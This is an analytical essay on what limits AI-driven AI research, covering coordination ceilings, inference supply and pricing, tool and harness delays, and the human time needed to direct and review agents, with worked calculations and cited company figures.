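Trammell gives two reasons why the second quantity is finite in AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once without shortening any of them. Faster chips would shorten them, which is a reason to value serial speed even when copies are plentiful. Second, agents must avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves sensibly over the promising directions.

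Trying every possibility at once is impossible even with enormous resources. If each weight in a ten-trillion-weight model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

The standard models of AI-driven growth omit this limit. In them, additional researchers bring diminishing returns, but enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell considers what happens once AI does all AI research and the number of artificial researchers explodes. If methods of coordination improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard result holds and progress accelerates. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.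 If they improve just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

The limit on coordination could appear late. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 agents and coordinate up to 10,000. If the number it can run grows tenfold a year and the number it can coordinate doubles, after one year it will have 10,000 agents and be able to coordinate 20,000. After two years it will have 100,000 but be able to coordinate only 40,000.

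The number of AI copies that can usefully work together on research could be high, because new copies start with identical knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately, while people need years of education and months of settling in. Trammell expects a large jump in the number of researchers that can usefully work together when machines take over. Identical knowledge is also a weakness, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, though further training could make the copies more varied. AI could speed up research in other ways, for instance if each copy develops better judgement about which experiments to run.

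Trammell gives no estimate of the ceiling, and believes that in the past a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit. The proposed way to measure the ceiling is to give growing numbers of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period and see when additional agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far the ceiling moves. The fixed period matters because a problem also gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements, which could look like a failure of coordination.

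The maximum number of useful agents also depends on how much there is to study. The duplicate-text project could hardly use a thousand agents, but a laboratory with hundreds of open questions might.

### How much inference researchers get

The most detailed figures on inference use come from OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. These amounts are based on the prices outside customers pay, which may differ from OpenAI's own costs. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

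Until June the organisation's agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each, or about 25 hours of agent time, for each human workday. The investor Tunguz points out that one AI running around the clock alongside a person working eight hours would already give a ratio of about three. An agent-workday measures running time and doesn't show how much useful work the agent did.

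According to Tunguz, the median was $14 a day in late March, so it rose about fortyfold in under five months. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's account "unusually granular", though the numbers are the company's measurements of its own staff. Anthropic has reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once. A count at one moment is hard to compare with OpenAI's ratio, which adds up hours over the day and divides them by staff time.

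By these numbers, large companies can supply a lot of inference to their own researchers. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford it. At $600 per researcher per day and 250 working days a year, a group of ten would spend $1.5 million a year, probably more than most university groups could find. The total amount of inference could therefore limit a university group, while a leading AI company using the same models is limited by something else.

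There is also some evidence of rationing, mostly of fast inference. OpenAI opened Ultrafast to selected customers in August and planned to expand access as capacity grew. In *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, OpenAI told applicants that capacity was limited and that it would choose among them by workload and availability. By November it had posted Ultrafast prices for four models, so the shortage may have eased.

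Ordinary fast mode also has limits. When a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may process some requests at standard speed and charge the standard rate. It advises customers using more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 per cent every fifteen minutes. At that pace a tenfold expansion takes about an hour and a half, which is a minor delay for a planned project but a real obstacle for someone who wants to launch thousands of fast agents at once. Speed guarantees also vary by model. In August, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* set a 99 per cent target of more than 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, but fast mode for the more capable GPT-6 Astra had no speed guarantee.

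Prices are mixed evidence of an inference shortage. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* covers a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which put the average Chinese price, adjusted for different billing methods, at 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 and 13.46 yuan in 2026. Daily use in June reached about 500 trillion tokens, nearly four times the December level. When price and quantity rise together, demand has usually grown faster than supply, but the average price could also have risen without a shortage if customers moved to better, more expensive models. Meanwhile, both American companies cut the standard price of their top models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for the versions they replaced. Such cuts would be surprising in a severe general shortage.

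### Testing whether inference binds

Heavy use alone doesn't show that inference is the binding constraint. Spending at OpenAI may have risen because the company made more inference available, or because its models became good enough to be worth using on longer tasks. The gap between the median researcher and the 90th percentile suggests that something other than supply limits how much inference many of the staff use, unless the company gives some of them much larger allowances. OpenAI does call computing power a gating factor, meaning that progress has to wait for it, but that includes the computing power for training and experiments as well as for the agents' own inference, all of which compete for chips.

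Fast modes speed up inference without changing the model, so a laboratory could use them to test how much speed limits research. It could randomly assign comparable projects to standard or fast inference, keep the tools and staff the same, and count the sound results each group finishes over several months. To test the supply of inference separately, it could give some teams a larger token budget at the same speed. If doubling the speed raised finished results by 50 per cent, inference speed would be a serious limit. If it raised them by 2 per cent while drafts piled up for review, human checking would be the more likely limit.

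Neither OpenAI's figures nor the announcements of the fast modes include a comparison of this kind, and apparently nobody had published one as of November 2026. The case that inference limits research rests on calculations of the time needed for long chains of reasoning, customers' willingness to pay for speed, and signs that the fastest services were scarce. Together these make it likely that inference limits some tasks, such as long chains of reasoning with quick automatic checks, and some organisations, such as those with small budgets. They are much weaker evidence that inference limits the pace of research at a large AI company.

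## Tools and working environments built for people

Each time an agent calls a tool, the model stops until the result comes back. How long that takes, and whether the agent can use the tool at all, depends on software that engineers mostly designed for people.

A slow tool eventually does what the agent needs. In the duplicate-text project, the filter script might spend twenty seconds loading software libraries each time it starts, and the laboratory's test suite might take ten minutes. A document store might accept only a hundred requests a minute, and a login might expire every hour.

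A missing affordance is an action that the agent can't take, or can take only clumsily. For example, the agent may have no account on the training cluster, or the cluster's control panel may have only charts and buttons, with no commands that a program could send. The agent may need a permission that only an absent colleague can grant. It may also start a new session with no record of what it worked out the day before.

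Slow tools lengthen a project and can also lead to untested code, because an agent with a time limit may skip a ten-minute test suite. A project can stop altogether if the tools give the agent no way to take a necessary step.

Many of these obstacles existed before agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes large organisations where builds and tests are too slow to run in full on every change and no single account can access all of the code.

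### Jeff Dean's argument about slow tools

Dean raised the problem of slow tools in March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, in a discussion with Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. According to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, he said that programmers rarely worry about how long it takes to start a C compiler, which turns source code into instructions a machine can run. Agents work so much faster than programmers that the same delay becomes serious. *What's coming next for LLMs and AI agents?* (2026), another account of the discussion, quotes his conclusion that "we're going to need to start to reengineer the tools".

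A second-hand version of the argument adds that agents work about 50 times as fast as people, and that even an infinitely fast model would make the whole job only two to three times as fast. Neither account of the discussion gives these figures, so their exact wording and basis are uncertain.

Suppose a programmer thinks and types for 60 seconds between runs of a compiler that takes one second. The compiler accounts for 1.6 per cent of her time, so hardly anyone would bother to speed it up. An AI agent that does the same thinking and typing 50 times as fast needs 1.2 seconds, so each cycle takes 2.2 seconds and the compiler accounts for 45 per cent of it. An infinitely fast agent would still need one second per cycle for the compiler, so it would be only 2.2 times as fast as the first agent.

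If an infinitely fast model would double an agent's speed, then by Amdahl's law tools take half of the agent's time, and if it would triple the speed, they take a third. This assumes that the gain is measured against an existing agent. Compared with the human programmer, the example's agent with an infinitely fast model is 61 times as fast.

### Where an agent's time goes

Several groups have measured how agents spend their running time, with very different results. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), inference took 71 to 98 per cent of the running time across all the benchmarks and models, which leaves at most 29 per cent for tools. Inference took the largest share, 96 to 98 per cent, on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark.

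*SPORK* (2026) reports that tools take up 16 per cent of running time for agents that query simulated company databases, 19 per cent for agents that search the web, and 37 per cent for agents that search the web and read the pages they find. All three figures are below half, although the paper claims that tool delays dominate agents' running time. The 16 per cent figure also depends partly on the experimenters' decision to make every simulated query take at least two seconds.

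In other measurements, running tools took more time than inference. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports tests in which agents had a fixed amount of time, and running tools used 54 to 73 per cent of it for every model. The smallest of three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated 127 tokens a second and spent only 30 per cent of its time generating them. It took 7.2 steps a minute, while the two larger Qwen models each took at least 6.0, so its speed gave it at most a fifth more steps.

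*TraceLab* (2026) covers coding sessions in which a person and an agent took turns. Of the 2,783 hours users spent waiting for responses, tools took 59.8 per cent and generation 41.0 per cent. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, probably because tool use and generation sometimes overlap.

*AgentCgroup* (2026) includes setup time, which the other measurements mostly leave out. Before an agent can start, a computer has to prepare a container (an isolated environment with the files and software for the task) and then load the agent. This setup took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time, while tools took 13 to 24 per cent and the model took 40 to 45 per cent.

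The table turns each result into the most that an infinitely fast model could achieve if everything else stayed the same.

| Measurement | Share of time outside the model | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 54–73% | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| *TraceLab*, response time only | 60% | 1.7 |
| *AgentCgroup*, with start-up | 55–60% | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| *AgentCgroup*, without start-up | 20–35% | 2.9 to 5.1 |
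| *SPORK* | 16–37% | 2.7 to 6.3 |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | 2–29% | 3.4 to 50 |

The two- to threefold gain that people attribute to Dean is plausible because it falls near the middle of this range, but no single figure fits agents in general. Much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. A question about a table of data may need only a few quick queries, while a change to a large program may need a long build and many tests. Even within *AgentCgroup*, the tool share of individual tasks ranged from 0 to 86 per cent once the agent had started.

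The shares also depend on the model's speed. Suppose an agent spends 80 per cent of its time on inference and 20 per cent on tools. OpenAI advertises that its Ultrafast service makes inference up to 14 times as fast. At that maximum, the job would take about 26 per cent of its former time, and tools would account for 78 per cent of what remains. At GTC, Dally said he could see relatively big models running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. At such speeds, nearly every agent in the table would spend most of its time waiting for tools. Further increases in inference speed therefore bring a laboratory smaller gains unless its tools improve too.

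Dean's compiler example concerns start-up time, but some delays have a different cause. Half of the tool calls in *TraceLab* took 0.3 seconds or less, while the average was 18.4 seconds, so the faster half accounted for less than 1 per cent of all tool time. Most of the delay came from a small number of long commands, and one call in a hundred took 3.6 minutes or more. A compiler that started instantly would hardly shorten these sessions, but a test suite that ran only the relevant tests might.

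Start-up matters much more in *AgentCgroup*. Eliminating it would make the tasks 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, about the same gain as from an infinitely fast model. But experimenters usually give every benchmark task a fresh environment. A researcher who keeps one environment open all day waits for start-up less often.

These comparisons leave out the time before the user's next message. When *TraceLab* includes it, it makes up 92.3 per cent of a session, so an instant model with instant tools would shorten the session by only about 8 per cent. The paper calls this time "human thinking", though it includes meals, meetings and work on other projects.

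### Keeping the model and changing the harness

An agent without the right tool may fail quickly, so timing it doesn't reveal that the tool is missing. A better test is to keep the model the same and change the harness.

The best-known early example is SWE-agent, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton University published in 2024. They argued that a language model is a new kind of computer user and needs an interface designed for it. Their interface showed the model one window of a file at a time and kept lists of search results short. Its editor rejected any change that contained a syntax error. On 300 real software problems, the model GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 per cent with this interface and 11 per cent with an ordinary command line.

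More recent comparisons use ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent must work out the rules and the goal, and it scores well if it takes few actions compared with people. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory.

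The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that shortens a long history as Codex does. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The company had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found a similar effect.

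ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table gives scores on a set of games that ARC Prize does not fully publish, and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

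| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is about as large when the setting is the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting, runs with the adapter were also about 3.66 times as fast and used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

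Model ability still mattered. On the Standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, a gain of 55 points from changing the model. Switching Astra's harness at the maximum setting added 36 points. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, a comparison that combines the two effects, and TNW acknowledged that it had done the same.

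Both harnesses changed what the model could remember between moves but not which moves it could make, so the scores are little evidence about the effects of permissions or access to equipment. The adapter adds retained reasoning and compaction together, so their separate contributions can't be determined from the scores. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so losing it may reduce their performance more than it would for models trained differently. And the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which research often lacks.

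Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. He also found that improving one part of a system often fails to improve the finished work. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a harness will raise its research output just because it triples a benchmark score.

### Whether better models make special harnesses unnecessary

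A custom interface may only make up for a weakness that the next model won't have. SWE-agent gives this objection some support. The SWE-agent team later released mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and newer models did well with it on the same family of tests. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness partly for this reason, since it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

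Astra's results only partly support the objection. Astra was far better than its predecessor at working from its own notes, but it still gained a great deal from better memory. Retained reasoning and compaction almost tripled Sol's score and multiplied Astra's by 1.6. It isn't clear whether this means the benefit is shrinking, because the two tests used different games and Astra's score had little room to rise further.

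The main reply is that some limits don't depend on the model. Even a highly capable agent can't legitimately use a cluster without an account, and a ten-minute test suite takes just as long whichever model starts it. Organisations also deliberately withhold some access, for reasons that a better model doesn't remove.

Still, a better model can reduce the time lost to slow tools by using them less. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the typical human player. An agent that needs half as many test runs spends half as long waiting for them, even if each run is as slow as before.

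A capable model can also write its own tools. ARC Prize describes another setup, PRO-LONG, in which researchers let Astra run code in an isolated environment. Astra needed this access to build its tools for a maze game with guards and patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols' movements, and finally one to check its predictions against the game.

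The objection is therefore most convincing for interfaces that keep a model from getting confused and for some kinds of memory, and least convincing for access and permissions. Slow tools fall in between, because a better model can call them less often but can't make each call faster without permission to change the tools.

### Rebuilding tools for agents

Dean said at GTC that coding tools were already changing and that business software would have to follow. He wants agents to work on spreadsheets and documents through commands instead of screens meant for people. Programs often offer such commands through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a 2024 standard for describing a program's functions to any compatible model.

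Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the same problem in many industries. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, he predicts that AI will use Excel, Photoshop and the chip-design software of Synopsys and Cadence, all made by people for people. He gives this as a reason for Nvidia to return to its older message about speeding up each industry's software. Nvidia sells the hardware for that, so his prediction is also a sales argument.

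Other engineers try to hide the delay instead of shortening it. If an agent needs three files, it can request them all at once. But *SPORK* reports that only 15 to 25 per cent of tool calls in two common benchmarks could run at the same time as the previous call, because an agent usually needs one result before it can choose its next action. Software can also start tools in advance when the sequence of steps is known, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes.

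*SPORK* therefore proposes letting the running model guess its next actions, so that tool calls overlap with other work. This resembles speculative decoding, which guesses tokens. Even perfect guesses give a limited speed-up. If tools take 37 per cent of the time and all of it overlaps with inference, the job still takes 63 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of 1.6 times. With a tool share of 16 per cent, the speed-up is only 1.2 times. Very long tool calls are also hard to overlap with a few seconds of inference. On the benchmark where agents search for and read web pages, half of the calls finished within 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

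Dally described how Nvidia replaced a chip-design method instead of adapting it. Whenever the company moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redesign up to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits that engineers assemble into a chip. This used to take a team of eight about ten months. NVCell, a program Nvidia built with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), now does the work with better results, according to Dally. However, NVCell is a specialised program, so this example doesn't show how much a general agent gains from faster tools.

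The clearest measured gains come from harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning, but those gains were measured on puzzle games. Neither account of the GTC discussion gives before-and-after figures for compilers, test suites or office software. The timing studies suggest that a laboratory could measure the effect with fairly little effort by keeping its containers running between tasks, or shortening its slowest tests, and then repeating the same projects with the same model. Finished projects would be a better measure than tool calls per hour, because an agent with faster tests may just run more of them.

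## Human time spent directing AI work

An agent with fast inference and good tools still needs someone to direct it. In the duplicate-text project, the researcher chooses the problem when she decides to use the chips to study duplicates rather than another question. She specifies the task by deciding how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates. While the agent works, she answers its questions, such as whether to delete translations of the same article. She also steps in when the run goes wrong, for example if the filter is deleting every page with a standard copyright notice.

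A researcher directing an AI agent can choose and specify several projects in advance, at a time that suits her. But questions and failures come up while the agent is running, and until she responds, the agent either waits or carries on with the wrong thing. Reviewing the finished result takes more of her time.

### How many agents one person can direct

Researchers in robotics studied a similar problem long before there were coding agents. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that term for the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. Fan-out rises when a robot can manage without attention for longer and when each interaction takes less time. The usual formula, which *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* discusses in connection with drones, is

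fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose an agent can work for 60 minutes unattended and then needs 15 minutes of a researcher's attention. While it works, she can attend to four others, so she can direct five in all. Attending to all five takes her 75 minutes, the same as each agent's full cycle, so adding a sixth would only make agents wait for her.

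| Unattended work | Attention each time | Agents one person can direct |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 |
| 4 hours | 15 minutes | 17 |
| 8 hours | 15 minutes | 33 |
| 4 hours | 60 minutes | 5 |

Longer unattended runs increase the number of agents a researcher can direct almost in proportion, as long as each intervention stays short. But interventions may take longer too, because after a four-hour run the agent has done more that the researcher needs to understand, and she remembers less of what she asked for. If each intervention then takes an hour, she is back to five agents.

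The formula also shows why faster inference may not raise the output of a researcher who already directs as many agents as she can. Suppose inference and tools become ten times as fast, so that an agent finishes its hour of work in six minutes and then needs the same 15 minutes of attention. Fan-out falls from 5 to 1.4. The researcher can still intervene only four times an hour, and each intervention still leads to the same amount of work, so her output stays the same. A colleague with a single agent would get much more done, because his cycle would shrink from 75 minutes to 21. To double the busy researcher's output, the agents would have to do twice as much work before needing help, or she would have to halve the time she spends on each intervention.

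Real fan-out is usually lower than the formula predicts. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next and false alarms don't count. AI agents often need help at the same time, and some of their questions are unnecessary. Switching between projects also takes time. If the researcher needs ten minutes to remember where a project stood before her 15 minutes of useful attention, she can direct only 3.4 agents.

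Neglect time also depends on how much she trusts the agent. If an agent can work well for an hour but she checks it after every 20 minutes of work and spends 15 minutes each time, her fan-out is 2.3. Trusting it too much also wastes time, since an agent that goes wrong after 20 minutes and runs for an hour wastes the other 40.

People can spend less time directing agents by letting one agent direct others and answer their questions. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once, but its count includes subagents, which other agents start. Someone with four agents running may be directing only one of them, so the count doesn't measure how many agents each person directs.

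### How much direction agents still need

In OpenAI's data from six months of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

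The figure gives the frequency of interventions but not their length, and fan-out depends on both. One five-minute correction is little time to spend for six hours of work, but an hour of explanation followed by two more corrections might not be worth it. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, on which people may have spent a lot of time before giving up.

The trend is clearer at Anthropic, which reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task fell steadily for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This looks better than OpenAI's result, but the companies sort tasks differently, and an average over six months would hide rapid improvement. Another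 Claude model judged Anthropic's sessions, so the success rate may partly depend on what that model counted as a correction.

Agents may also need less detailed instructions than they used to. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer at Anthropic gave Claude a goal, some text about the incident and access to the cluster, but no method. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Stopping crashes is an unusually easy goal to specify, though, because everyone can agree on whether they have stopped.

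Agents also seem to be reducing one form of human direction, helping colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to spend the time improving other systems. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

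Agents have taken on less of the planning than of other work. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens. Token counts probably understate the importance of planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take a million tokens. They also don't measure how often researchers followed an agent's advice. But OpenAI separately states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

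### A test of research judgement

Research taste is skill in choosing worthwhile problems and experiments. Anthropic tested a small part of it, choosing the next step in an investigation. Its staff took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, they found a moment when the researcher's choice sent the work off course for a while. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what each would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

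There were 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Because the sample is small, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test makes the models look better than they would in ordinary work, because Anthropic selected only moments when the researcher was already known to have made a poor choice. Anthropic acknowledges that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison between models and people, and uses the researcher's choice as a fixed standard for comparing one model with another.

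The company also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If a share d of a researcher's decisions were detours and all the rest were strong moves, Mythos Preview's overall success rate would be roughly

0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

This reaches 50 per cent only when d is about 0.68, so the model would match the researcher overall only if about two thirds of her decisions were detours. The estimate is rough, because many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and the 20 per cent figure may not apply to Mythos Preview.

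The result on strong moves also shows that the judge didn't simply prefer anything a Claude model wrote. Hindsight is harder to rule out, because the judge could see where the researcher's step had led, while nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might also have led to a detour. A stronger test would pick moments at random, have models and researchers propose next steps without knowing the outcome, and carry out both proposals.

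Even a perfect result would cover only part of research taste. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from carrying out tasks others have specified, to designing their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. Choosing the next step in an investigation belongs mostly to the second of these stages. It still matters because such choices make up much of a research day, and a model that makes them well can work longer without help.

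### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic also published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, on which AI "collaborates" at level 3 and "leads" at level 4. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, which means full autonomy.

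According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that other laboratories have no standard method for producing comparable figures.

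A person still supervises the work that Claude "leads", and the rapid rise may exaggerate the change in human effort. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the models could bring them all to level 4 within a few months.

A simple calculation shows how much human time AI-assisted work could still take. Suppose the index's shares match how people used to divide their time, so that Claude now leads 26 per cent of the work, collaborates on 64 per cent and does little on the other 10. Suppose also that people need a tenth of their former time for the work Claude leads, half for the collaborative work and all of it for the rest. They would then need 45 per cent of their former time, and could do about 2.2 times as much work in the same hours. Nearly three quarters of the remaining human time would go to the collaborative work, under the close direction that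 level 3 requires. If Claude instead led 52 per cent of the work and collaborated on 38 per cent, people could do about 2.9 times as much as before.

The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff in autumn 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi quotes the public findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. It saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this assessment.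 That list does not include human time, so the finding leaves open whether directing AI work is a bottleneck.

### Two views of research taste

Research taste, the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, could be a lasting human advantage. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data may not give AI this judgement, and that AI might need a new kind of design to acquire it. One plausible reason is that AI has far fewer clear examples of it to learn from. A model can learn to code from millions of tests that pass or fail within seconds, but a choice of research problem may take months to prove right or wrong, and nobody learns what the rejected problems would have produced.

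The current division of work fits this view. One Anthropic employee thought people still had an advantage in "seeing the bigger picture". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his.

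The other view is that models will acquire taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes, which models once did badly. Its most direct evidence is the next-step test, but that test covers only small decisions within a session. OpenAI is planning on similar progress. According to Fortune, OpenAI's current "research intern" works under human direction, but the automated researcher the company hopes to have by March 2028 would set its own research questions.

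Researchers have disagreed about how far AI will automate their work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual path from coding help to autonomous discovery. One scientist at a leading AI company thought a model that was really good at coding would already be close to very good at machine-learning research. The academics were more sceptical that automation would lead to explosive growth. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the study recruited many of them through work on self-improving AI, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. The interviews also predate Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

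Field and colleagues describe AI's role in research as growing in three stages. At first AI makes researchers faster, but human oversight limits the gain. Later it handles parts of a project while people still set the high-level direction, and finally it runs complete research cycles. A professor in the study predicted that at this last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try hard to remove people from the process.

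Taste might also matter less as experiments take less time and compute. Suppose one of twenty ideas is good. A researcher with excellent taste might find it on her second try, while someone choosing at random would need 10.5 tries on average. That difference hardly matters if each try takes an agent a few minutes, but it matters a great deal if each requires a large training run.

In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents needed little human judgement once they had a clear score to improve. They studied whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed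 every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which suggests that the score didn't fully measure what the researchers wanted.

Anthropic argues that AI research would keep accelerating even if models never developed good research taste. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most other progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people spend most of their time choosing directions while Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more work. However, when work is easier to carry out, there is also more of it to choose from. Anthropic's staff already produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

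## Human time spent checking AI work

People spend time directing an agent before and during a task, and more time checking its work afterwards. In the duplicate-text project, checking still took four hours with a fast coding agent, and its share of the project's time rose from a fifth to more than a third.

### What it costs to delegate a task

On average, the human time that a delegated task takes is

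time to ask + time to review + chance of failure × time to redo

Suppose a task would take a researcher 120 minutes. She needs 10 minutes to write a request to an AI model and 30 to review the result, and 40 per cent of results are so poor that she has to do the task herself. Delegating the task then takes an average of 10 + 30 + 0.4 × 120 = 88 minutes of her time, which is only about 1.4 times as fast as doing it alone. This leaves out the model's running time because she can do other work while she waits.

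| Change | Her average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 minutes | 1.4 |
| The model answers instantly | 88 minutes | 1.4 |
| Review takes 15 minutes | 73 minutes | 1.6 |
| Failures fall to 20 per cent | 64 minutes | 1.9 |
| The model never fails | 40 minutes | 3.0 |
| It never fails and review takes 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 4.8 |

If the model failed more than two thirds of the time, she would save time by not using it. She can also ask again after a failure. Each attempt takes her 40 minutes and has a 60 per cent chance of success, so she would need 67 minutes on average to get a correct result, or longer if the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

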